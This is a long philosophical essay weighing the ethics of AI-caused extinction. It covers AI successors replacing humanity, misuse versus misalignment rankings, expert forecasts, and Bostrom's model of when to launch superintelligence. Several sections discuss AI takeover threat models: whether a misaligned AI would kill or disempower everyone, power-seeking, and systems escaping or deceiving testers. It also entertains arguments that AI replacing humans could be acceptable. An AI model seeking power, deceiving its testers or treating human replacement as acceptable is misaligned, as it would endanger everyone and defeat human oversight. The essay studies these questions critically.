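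Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers the permanent loss of our potential for a desirable future as well as extinction, so he can still call the survival in the third row a catastrophe when the AI is unconscious.

Finneron-Burns argues that people choose a definition according to what they value about humans. If a virus permanently destroyed everyone's ability to reason, *Homo sapiens* would survive, but she suspects many of us would say humanity had ended, because we care about what humans can do. But if abilities are all that matter, a machine with the same abilities should be just as good, or better. The philosopher Derek Shiller accepted this in 2017, arguing that if artificial beings would have much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so that they can have the resources.

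She resists this with a distinction from Bernard Williams. From the point of view of the universe, it may not matter whether humans or machines do science, but it can matter *to us*, because we feel kinship with our own kind. In her view, it would be no better for intelligent machines to outlive us than for nothing to survive us. That seems too strong. Kinship can explain why we would rather have human successors, but not why a thriving civilization of conscious machines would be no better than an empty planet. A childless woman may wish she had a daughter to leave her house to and still be glad that a stranger will be happy there.

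Mogensen describes a definition between these. Perhaps future beings should count as human if they developed from us through changes we could endorse, however alien they have become. Digital descendants who gradually came to hold better values than ours, for good reasons, could then count as human, but an AI that seized control would not, even if it resembled us more closely.

### Barnett's dilemma

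The AI researcher Matthew Barnett uses the possibility of successors to challenge people who want to slow AI down. Many of them argue that extinction would destroy an enormous future, so that even a small reduction in the risk is worth years of delay. Barnett replies that this is true of an asteroid, which would leave no civilization behind, but may not be true of AI. Machines that took over could fill the future with valuable lives of their own. His challenge is a dilemma:

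1. If we care impartially about all welfare, we shouldn't mind whether humans or AI systems have the good lives. Replacement then costs far less than the loss of the whole future, and may cost very little.
2. If we care particularly about people now alive, their deaths would be a disaster. But AI might also cure the diseases that will otherwise kill them, so unless the risk is high, they may gain from getting it sooner.

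Barnett thinks that those who reject both options usually value the human species as a category above the welfare of its members, much as a nationalist may value the nation above its citizens. He compares an AI takeover to each generation dying and leaving the world to people who didn't exist before. He doesn't claim that human extinction would be fine, and he allows that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay, for example if they believe AI systems will lack consciousness. But he complains that people seldom give evidence for this.

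The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because on the total view even a small difference in quality can outweigh the loss to everyone now alive. On Sagan's figures, future people would have 30 quadrillion good years. If an AI civilization produced 99% as much good, the shortfall would be 300 trillion years, about 900 times what everyone now alive would lose by dying. The shortfall would be smaller than the loss to the living only if the AI civilization came within about a thousandth of one percent of the human one. By the same arithmetic, if the AI civilization were 1% better, the total view would favour replacing us, even violently. Impartial utilitarians therefore can't treat replacement as a minor matter, and to judge it they would need to know which civilization would be better, which nobody knows.

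Barnett says we have no reason to assume that an AI civilization would be worse than a human one, since it could be worth much more or much less. But not knowing which is true doesn't mean that the two possibilities balance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the successors would have no experiences, and that their lives would then be worth nothing. For their civilization to have the same expected value as ours, it would have to be twice as good as ours if they did have experiences. That is conceivable, because digital minds, as Mogensen notes, would be easy to copy and might be capable of kinds of experience that no biological creature can have. But this could make their suffering far worse as well as their happiness greater.

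Such minds could also exist without human extinction. The largest estimates of future lives include digital people, and humans who kept control of AI could create them too. A utilitarian should therefore compare a future that AI systems control alone with one that humans help to shape. Humans might treat digital minds badly, though. Mogensen mentions the fear that we would see them mainly as tools, and our treatment of farm animals gives some reason for it.

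### What AI successors might lack

The most basic doubt is whether AI successors would feel anything. Many philosophers think that only beings capable of good or bad experiences matter morally. If they are right, a galaxy full of intelligent but unconscious machines is worth no more than an empty one. A minority view is that preferences can matter even without experience, and Barnett finds this kind of view attractive. An AI dangerous enough to take over would probably pursue goals, so it might have preferences in this sense. But a thermostat also acts as if it had a goal, and it isn't clear what more a system needs before its goals matter morally.

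Conscious successors might still care about nothing worthwhile. An AI system that wanted only to build as many computers as possible might be conscious but see no reason to create happy minds or prevent suffering. The future would then contain little good, however long it lasted. Barnett replies that these systems won't have random goals, because people will train them on human writing and shape them to be useful to humans. That is somewhat reassuring, but people worry about misaligned systems, whose training has failed in some important way.

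Finally, successors could have pleasant lives that leave out much of what we care about, such as friendship, humour or music. Barnett's critics say the next generation of humans will have most of our values because they share our biology and grow up among us, and that we can't expect this of AI. He answers that judging AI by human values assumes what he is questioning. This is a fair reply to a strict utilitarian, who thinks pleasure is equally good wherever it occurs. It is less effective against people like Parfit's second group, who think achievement and moral progress matter as well as happiness. They can judge an AI civilization by the same standard as a human one, and might find it better or worse.

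Barnett's charge of favouritism towards our own species also seems too quick. He says he cares more about his family and friends than about strangers, but thinks such attachment should be to particular people who already exist. Yet many people care about grandchildren they don't have yet, and would not feel the same about a stranger's. Others value humanity as they might value a language or a tradition, without thinking that its members' pain matters more than anyone else's. These attachments aren't necessarily irrational, but they don't have the force that the total view gets from counting vast numbers of future lives. Someone who opposes replacement because of them has to decide how much humanity's survival is worth on some basis other than Sagan's figure of 500 trillion lives.

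The reasons for valuing humanity also have different implications for AI. Someone with Cohen's bias could reject even a superior successor. But if part of the loss is unfinished science, as Knutzen thinks, an AI civilization that came to understand nature could finish that work for us.

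## Misalignment and misuse: how each view ranks them

People who want to make AI safer often have to choose between working on misalignment and misuse. On most views about extinction, the choice depends on how likely each is to cause a disaster, how many people the disaster would kill, and how likely it is to kill everyone.

Misuse and misalignment of AI could each cause human extinction or stop short of it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all humans according to who, if anyone, meant to kill: states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. So misuse can end in extinction even if the people responsible wanted to kill only their enemies, while a misaligned AI might take control but leave most people alive.

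### Four endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish recoverable disasters from three permanent outcomes. Equivalence views and the total view differ on what is bad about each:

| Endpoint | What happens | Harm on an equivalence view | Further loss on the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable disaster | Many people may die, but the survivors keep or rebuild a viable civilization | The deaths and suffering | Little, if the recovery is complete |
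| Permanent collapse | People survive but can never rebuild one | The deaths, and worse lives for the survivors | Most of the future, if few people live and they live badly |
| Permanent loss of control | People survive, perhaps in comfort, but can never again steer civilization | Whatever harm people suffer under the new order | Anything from very little to more than the whole future, if later lives are miserable |
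| Extinction | Nobody survives | 8.3 billion early deaths | All future human lives |

Two disasters might kill the same number of people but have different long-term outcomes, because only one might also destroy the knowledge and cooperation that survivors need to rebuild. Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why survivors could never rebuild, since even a thousand years of poverty would be recoverable if people eventually did. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would survive, given that people live all over the world and don't all depend on the same infrastructure. Loss of control doesn't require a disaster. People might hand one decision after another to AI systems that decide better than they do, and eventually find that they can't regain control of them.

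### A worked example

Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone uses AI to kill half of humanity, after which the survivors recover, and a 0.5% chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone. These figures are only illustrative. They give:

- *Misuse:* 2% × 4.15 billion = 83 million expected deaths
- *Misalignment:* 0.5% × 8.3 billion = 41.5 million expected deaths

Someone who holds an equivalence view and counts deaths should put misuse first. To see when the order changes, let extinction be *k* times as bad as the deaths it involves. Misalignment comes first if:

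*k > (chance of the misuse disaster × share of people it kills) ÷ chance that misalignment kills everyone*

Here the right-hand side is 0.02 × 0.5 ÷ 0.005, or 2. Misalignment ranks first only if extinction is more than twice as bad as the deaths it involves, so the absence of people afterwards must be worse than another 8.3 billion deaths. Someone who thinks humanity's survival is worth a billion lives has a *k* of about 1.1 and should rank misuse first. On Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, *k* is about 60,000.

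Different facts can also reverse the order. If the misuse disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the right-hand side would be 0.4, and even someone who counts only deaths should put misalignment first. If the chance that misalignment kills everyone were one in 10,000, misalignment would come first only if *k* were above 100. But for someone with a *k* of 60,000, misalignment comes first unless its chance of killing everyone is below about one in six million.

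### What forecasters expect

Recent forecasts don't fit neatly into this formula. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026, which asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median AI expert gave these odds:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
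| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

At today's population, such a catastrophe would kill at least 830 million people, so a 10% chance of one means at least 83 million expected deaths. The report gives no separate odds for extinction, or for misuse and misalignment, so we can't use these figures to rank misuse against misalignment.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 AI risks using a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over several rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they saw a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took extra precautions. Even with practical safeguards, they put the chance of catastrophic harm above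 10% both for this risk and for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

These odds are much higher than the Institute's, mainly because the study sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe. It counts a million deaths as catastrophic, and also a loss of $100 billion that kills nobody. Its category of dangerous capabilities covers harm from both misuse and misalignment. The study shows that experts worry about both, but it doesn't show which would kill more people.

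Some researchers give far higher odds of extinction itself. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50% without giving a date. Even Hubinger's figure is more than twice the median estimate in the Institute's survey, which was for a much less deadly catastrophe by 2050 and assumed rapid progress.

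Another common figure comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median answer was 5% and the average 16.2%, but the question asked about extinction *or* similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. That wording suits someone who cares mainly about the long-term future but is much less useful to someone with an equivalence view, because disempowerment might not kill anyone.

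An older exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, did ask separately about mass death and extinction. It ran in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and its results came out in 2023. Its AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, so they expected about one such catastrophe in four to leave almost no one. (The tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.) Its superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave pathogens a 1.8% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and about a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, or one catastrophe in 180. These ratios come from different groups, so the comparison is rough. But both groups thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause either outcome, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's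 *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

AI may since have made engineered pandemics more likely. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate would rise to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

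Suppose the chance of a much larger engineered pandemic also rose fivefold. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity at 0.8%. That would become 4%, well above the 2.1% they gave for AI, so someone who counts deaths might rank pandemics first. Someone who cares mostly about the future might not, because the chance of extinction from pathogens would still be only about 0.05%. Nobody knows whether the largest pandemics would become more likely at the same rate as smaller ones.

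### Would an AI takeover kill everyone?

The ranking also depends on what a misaligned AI would do with its power. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them all, because it would have other uses for the energy in living things and in the sun, and because people left alive might build a rival superintelligence. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car was invented, and which remain mostly because some people like having them around. Soares thinks that making an AI care about us even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

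The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, not 99%. He estimates that sparing us would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources an AI could otherwise have, so even a faint preference for our survival might be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on preserving the environment or on treating fictional characters well. Christiano worries more about AI systems at war with one another, which couldn't risk even a short delay for our sake, and about weaker systems that could win only by killing people.

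Soares agrees that an AI might well care a little about something like humans. But he thinks it might replace us with a version it liked better, much as people who set out to protect nature might end up redesigning it.

Ryan Greenblatt guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people killed is about half (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35). He thinks the most likely cause of extinction is runaway industrial growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable, but that the AI could keep people alive by slowing that growth for less than a month. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

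These guesses change the worked example. If the chance of a takeover is 2%, the chance of extinction is still 0.5%. But takeovers that leave survivors also kill people, which raises the expected death toll from 41.5 million to about 83 million, the same as for misuse. Someone with an equivalence view would then have no reason to rank either risk above the other.

Greenblatt doesn't think that whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people should affect most people's decisions much, and Christiano says something similar about his own priorities. They hold this view because they care a great deal about the future that humanity would lose either way. The difference matters a lot to someone who counts only deaths. In the example, misalignment is half as bad as misuse if it kills 25% of people, and almost twice as bad if it kills 90%.

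Misalignment might also ruin us without a sudden takeover. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, calls deliberate extermination "a pretty wild corner case" of how capable agents get what they want. More often they earn money, invest it, make allies and persuade people. If AI systems with their own goals did all of this better than we can, people would gradually lose their income and influence, and perhaps even the means to stay alive. Grace's argument therefore still allows for human extinction, but through a process that might look like ordinary competition.

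It is also unclear whether AI systems would seek total power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals. But he points out that money would be useful to him too, and he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI would have to care remarkably little about such things to disempower all of humanity.

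Thorstad's evidence that advanced AI won't be like this is weaker. He told a language model to imagine it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research. But a power-seeking AI would also have good reason to give that answer.

### Suffering, lost years and the lost future

An Epicurean who counts only harms to people compares the pain, fear and grief that each disaster would cause. In the worked example, the misuse disaster leaves 4.15 billion survivors. If each grieved for a year, a 2% chance of the disaster would mean 83 million expected years of grief, in addition to the victims' pain. An AI that killed everyone at once and without warning would cause no suffering, so this Epicurean would rank misuse first however likely that kind of extinction was. But if extinction came through a slow decline like the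 one Grace describes, with ten years of fear and poverty for 8.3 billion people, even a 0.5% chance of it would mean 415 million expected years of suffering, five times the expected grief from misuse.

A deprivation theorist would again rank misuse as worse. If people have an average of 40 years left, the expected loss is 3.3 billion years of life from misuse and 1.7 billion from misalignment. Misalignment would rank as worse only if the victims of misuse had less than 20 years left on average, which is hard to imagine in a disaster that kills half of humanity. A misuse disaster might also set medicine back, and the loss would then include the years of life taken from survivors who died for lack of a cure.

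On the total view, the chance of losing the future matters far more than the death toll. For misuse, that chance is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the probability that humanity never recovers from it. If 1 in 20 such disasters led to permanent collapse, the 2% risk of misuse would carry a 0.1% risk of losing the future, a fifth of the risk from misalignment. The two risks would be equal only if 1 in 4 such disasters led to permanent collapse.

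This comparison may understate the risk from misalignment, because humanity could lose its future in an AI takeover even if nobody died. If the chance of a takeover is 2%, nearly all of that risk may count on the total view, not just the 0.5% that ends in extinction, unless AI successors would have good lives. Someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake may think a takeover that leaves humanity alive is much less bad than extinction, although Frick wants humanity to flourish, not just survive.

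### Permanent tyranny

Humanity could also lose its future through misuse that doesn't kill many people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state with superintelligent AI might come to dominate all others. Past tyrannies have ended when soldiers changed sides, workers went on strike or foreign armies invaded. A world government that used AI systems as soldiers and workers, and had no foreign rivals, would be much harder to overthrow.

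Some evidence suggests that experts take this kind of danger seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. But countries can recover from authoritarian rule, so this isn't an estimate of how likely a permanent, worldwide tyranny is.

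Tyranny is also hard to compare with deaths. Saeri and colleagues put permanent authoritarian rule in the same category of harm as a million deaths, and they acknowledge that 100 million might have been a better match. On the total view, even that could be far too low. If a tyranny halved the value of the lives of Sagan's 500 trillion future people, it would be as bad as preventing 250 trillion of those lives.

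Suppose, again only for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of a permanent tyranny that kills nobody, makes the remaining years of everyone now alive a quarter less good, and halves the value of the future. If one misuse disaster in 20 leads to permanent collapse, the three dangers compare as follows:

| | Misuse disaster (2%) | Extinction by misaligned AI (0.5%) | Permanent tyranny (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
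| Expected deaths | 83 million | 41.5 million | None |
| Good years lost by people now alive | 3.3 billion | 1.7 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Expected share of the future's value lost | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Tyranny ranks last if only the losses of people now alive count, but it ties with extinction on the total view. It is worse than extinction if life under it would be as bad as life in a free future would be good. The loss would then be twice the value of that whole future, so a 1% chance of tyranny would be as bad as a 2% chance of extinction.

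People who accept the asymmetry about happy and miserable children also have reason to fear a miserable tyranny more than extinction. They have more trouble explaining what is wrong with a tyranny where life is barely worth living. Most people born under it would never have existed in a freer world, so it's hard to say that it makes them worse off.

Trying to prevent tyranny can make loss of control more likely. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries racing to build superintelligence before their rivals may neglect safety, and that the race could also start a war. Suppose a rival's victory would destroy half the value of the future and loss of control would destroy all of it. If racing lowers the chance that the rival wins by two percentage points, the total view favors racing only if the chance of losing control rises by less than one point. Counting the risk of war makes the acceptable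 increase smaller still. Someone who counts only deaths would have no reason to race against a tyranny that killed nobody.

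## Delay, if only people now alive count

The world's 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people now alive. Suppose advanced AI would end all these deaths on the day it arrived. If it were delayed by a year, 62 million people would die in the meantime, so the delay would save lives overall only if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Cutting that chance from 5% to 4% would save 83 million lives in expectation, which is more than the delay would lose, but cutting it from 1% to 0.5% would save only 41.5 million.

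This headcount treats all deaths as equal losses, although many of the people who die in a given year are old. That is reasonable if AI would cure ageing, since an 85-year-old who just missed the cure would lose centuries, as a child would. But if AI could give everyone only ten more years, the people who died during a year's delay would lose 620 million years between them, while extinction would take about 50 years from each of 8.3 billion people. On these figures, the delay would save as many years of life as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.15 percentage points.

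On the Epicurean view, delay harms people only through another year of illness, painful dying and bereavement that AI might have prevented. An Epicurean who counts only suffering should therefore launch AI at once, even if it were almost certain to kill everyone, provided it did so painlessly and without warning. An Epicurean who also regrets the good life that a death prevents, as in McMahan's fallback position, can use the same calculation as a deprivation theorist.

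### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom measures the tradeoff in years of life. In his view, deciding whether and when to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is like deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. He thinks some writers are wrong to compare building it to playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas most people now alive will die within decades if nobody builds superintelligence.

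His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone will have the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year and never aged could expect to live about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

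*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

So *x* can be as high as 97%. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to cure, the limit falls to 33%. Bostrom calls the figure of 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections, but it is conservative only if superintelligence can cure ageing and everyone gets the cure.

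In a footnote, he says that *x* could also stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch would then pass the test if it were certain to kill 96% of people but gave the other 4% another 1,400 years each, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people would accept such a launch. Exposing everyone to the same 96% risk is at least fairer, but anyone who rejects the launch with certain deaths must care about something besides the average number of years.

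### How long to wait

Launching now or never are rarely the only options, since safety research might lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom gives a formula for the wait that maximizes the life expectancy of people now alive:

*t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]*

- *t\** is the best time to wait, in years.
- *p₀* is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers that chance. If it removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so progress of 10% a year gives an *r* of about 0.105.
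- *m₀* is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m₁* is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- *ln* is the natural logarithm. If the amount in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Suppose the risk today is 20% and safety work removes 10% of what remains each year. The amount in brackets is 0.2 × 0.130 ÷ 0.0243, or about 1.07, and the best wait is about eight months. If the risk today is 50%, the amount is about 2.68 and the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 18.6%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but each person would have a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Since the launch has an 81% chance of success, that would lower each person's chance of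 living to see a successful launch by about two percentage points too.

Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. In the model, if the risk is 50% today and research removes 1% of it each year, launching at once is best because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best wait is 9.4 years if research removes 10% a year, but it falls to 3.9 years at 50% and 1.7 years at 90% because the safety work is finished sooner.

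Waiting longer than the model's optimum reduces life expectancy only slightly. If the risk today is 20%, people can expect to live about 1,121 more years with a launch after eight months and about 1,094 with a launch after five years, a reduction of 2.4%.

A failed launch might also leave survivors. If Greenblatt is right that an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, an 18.6% expected share of deaths corresponds to a 37% chance of a takeover. The acceptable risk of misalignment in the model is then higher, but only if the survivors would live as long and as well as people would after a success, which seems unlikely.

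### A death rate that is too high

The formula supports launching at a much higher risk than the headcount does, mainly because of the death rate. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives people 40 more years on average, but it implies about 208 million of them will die in the next year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive have a low chance of dying soon and a much higher one later. The difference matters a great deal for a delay of a few years, but it doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching.

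If we use the real death rate of 0.75% in the same formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%. That takes about 11 years if the risk starts at 20% and about 20 years if it starts at 50%. The formula somewhat overstates these waits, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, the eight-month answer comes largely from a simplified death rate, and a more realistic one would justify waiting years at the same starting risk.

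### Discounting and caution

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in other ways. The table shows the best wait when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions in the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
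| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Extra years are worth less the more a person has | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting matters more than these waits suggest. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and one of 40 years has a present value of about 18. With discounting, a successful launch makes people's prospects less than twice as good, instead of 35 times as good. When the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%.

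On McMahan's account, our ties to our future selves weaken over time, which is one reason to discount the distant centuries that make up most of the 1,400 years.

### Pausing late

So far, safety progress in the model has been steady. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have the finished system, because they can test it directly and use its abilities in their work. In one of his scenarios, the remaining risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that and 2% from then on. The first sixteen months would cut the risk by nearly half, and the next five years would cut what was left by less than a quarter.

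Suppose the system is five years away and safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. Under the model, the best pause before launch is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and about sixteen months if it is 50%. If the system could be built immediately, the best choice at either level of risk would be to build it and then pause for sixteen months. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for building quickly and then pausing before launch.

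The advice to hurry depends on a burst of progress that he argues for but can't measure in advance. It also assumes that people can safely keep a finished system while they study it. If the system could escape or deceive its testers, much of the danger would come from building it, and a pause before release would be too late to prevent that danger.

In another version of the model, the developers don't know how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone fails a test 20% of the time, so passing one test is only weak evidence of safety. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the scenario where the system is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other scenarios it shortens the pause.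 Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The best length of wait also depends on how death rates change in the meantime. If AI short of superintelligence made the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make bioweapons, more people would die during the wait. If ordinary medicine slowed ageing, far fewer would. Bostrom imagines that we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though anyone deciding how long to wait would need to know.

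### Old and young

An average for everyone alive hides a sharp conflict of interest between people with high and low death rates. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, a person whose chance of dying is 10% a year should want to launch once the risk is below about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that a successful launch would give her. She would lose almost nothing by waiting another year, so she should want to delay until the risk is very small or she starts to age.

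Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have reason to want an earlier launch than those who are healthy and comfortable. Many people think the worse off should get extra weight, and he argues that this favours launching sooner, because the worst off have less to lose and less time to wait. The elderly may care about their grandchildren, who could wait longer, but younger people also care about their parents, and he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

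It is less clear that the old are worse off. A woman of 85 has few years left, but she has already had more life than most people ever get. Bostrom doubts that this weakens her claim. He imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, with a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it merely from having lived less so far.

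On the *full cup* view, which he also considers, it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live beyond that age. This view undermines most of the case for haste. Suppose a woman of 30 can expect to live 37 of the 40 years left until she is 70, and a successful launch would raise that to 39. If later years add nothing, she should accept a risk of at most about 5%, compared with 97% in the original test. (A large improvement in the quality of those years would raise the limit.)

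Bostrom replies that we undervalue late years because we associate them with pain, loneliness and decline, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that life is still valuable after 70, but much weaker evidence that a person's nine-hundredth year would be worth having.

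### Whose decision is it?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom has "not a word about consent". He thinks anyone who wants to build superintelligence should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, since that would amount to a ban.

The comparison with surgery supports him here. A patient can refuse an operation even if it would probably lengthen her life, and her refusal affects mainly herself. Whoever launches superintelligence makes that choice for everyone, including people who refused. In the comments on his paper, Bostrom answers a similar objection by saying that patients can make their own decisions and still want an analysis of the tradeoffs. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't establish who may act on the result.

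Häggström also thinks the model leaves out what people want. He doubts that an average person, if asked, would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks they would more likely find the question crazy. He cites no survey, but people clearly care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many people now alive want their children to grow up and humanity to continue, so even a view that counts only the living has a reason to include these wishes. Bostrom acknowledges them but doesn't include them in his figures.

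Häggström argues that choosing to study only existing people is itself irresponsible, because it lets Bostrom reach reckless conclusions and then disown them. Bostrom says he doesn't endorse this perspective as the whole truth and considers it one part of a more plausible view. It is normal in philosophy to work out what one part of a view implies, but there is a danger that someone will quote the 97% figure as advice.

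The dying could object that they didn't consent to a delay either, but a failed launch kills people, whereas a delay leaves them to die of illnesses they would have had anyway. Many people think killing is worse than failing to save. If it is twice as bad, a year's delay needs to cut the risk by only about 0.37 percentage points to break even. But a government that forbids others to develop a cure may be harder to excuse than a scientist who doesn't look for one, because it is more like someone who stops a willing surgeon from operating.

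### How much safety does a year buy?

People who debate delay online often disagree about how much it would reduce the risk. Some expect a well-timed pause of five years to halve the risk, because it would allow far more safety research before the dangerous step. Others doubt that even a long delay would make much difference. By the headcount, a five-year delay would lose about 310 million lives, or 3.7% of people now alive. Halving the risk would therefore save more lives than the delay loses if the risk starts above about 7.5%. With the higher death rate in Bostrom's formula, the risk would have to start above about 20%.

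At today's death rate, about 7.5% of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, so the delay would have to lower a 20% risk to 12.5% to make up for those deaths. Safety work could do this by removing just 5% of the remaining risk each year. The case for delay is even stronger if weaker AI systems, under reliable human control, could begin curing diseases during those ten years.

The reason to accept a 0.75% risk of extinction to save one year is to get a cure for ageing, and once people have the cure they have no need to take the risk again. People sometimes object that accepting it would be disastrous as a general policy, since taking that risk every year for a century would give a 53% chance of ending humanity. This objection applies if AI companies keep launching riskier systems that never deliver the cure.

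Some proposals involve much longer delays. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to make it safe, and accepts that this means giving up some of AI's benefits. At today's death rate, more than a fifth of the people now alive would die within thirty years. If the risk today is 10%, a figure the proposal attributes to many experts, a thirty-year delay fails the headcount test even if it removes the risk completely. The delay passes easily for anyone who thinks superintelligence built today would almost certainly kill everyone. Even Bostrom's basic formula gives a wait of more than 35 years if the risk is 99% and falls by 1% a year.

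A delay might also never end. In the LessWrong forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause now would probably lead to a long slump. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In Bostrom's model, permanent abandonment is nearly as bad for people now alive as extinction, because it leaves them 40 more years of life instead of 1,400. If the risk of extinction is 20%, a pause with a 5% chance of becoming permanent has to lower that risk by slightly more than four percentage points just to make up for the chance of permanence. But a slump need not be permanent, and the investment boom could collapse even without a pause.

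Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. It could move AI development into secret military projects or to less cautious countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, which could make AI progress dangerously sudden when it resumed. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require a powerful system of control that later turned totalitarian. He considers it less risky for a leading company to pause on its own, because that pause would end when a competitor caught up. Because of risks like these, he says his models don't imply any particular policy.

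### Does a delay in AI delay the cures?

The headcount is based on the assumption that a one-year delay in AI makes every cure arrive a year later. That may not be true, because a promising drug still has to go through trials, manufacturing and distribution. For this reason, Bostrom doesn't expect medical discoveries by AI that falls short of superintelligence to reduce death rates quickly.

Superintelligence might shorten the wait by designing better trials, or by predicting a drug's effects well enough that fewer trials are needed. But if it made discoveries much faster than people could test them, testing would become the bottleneck.

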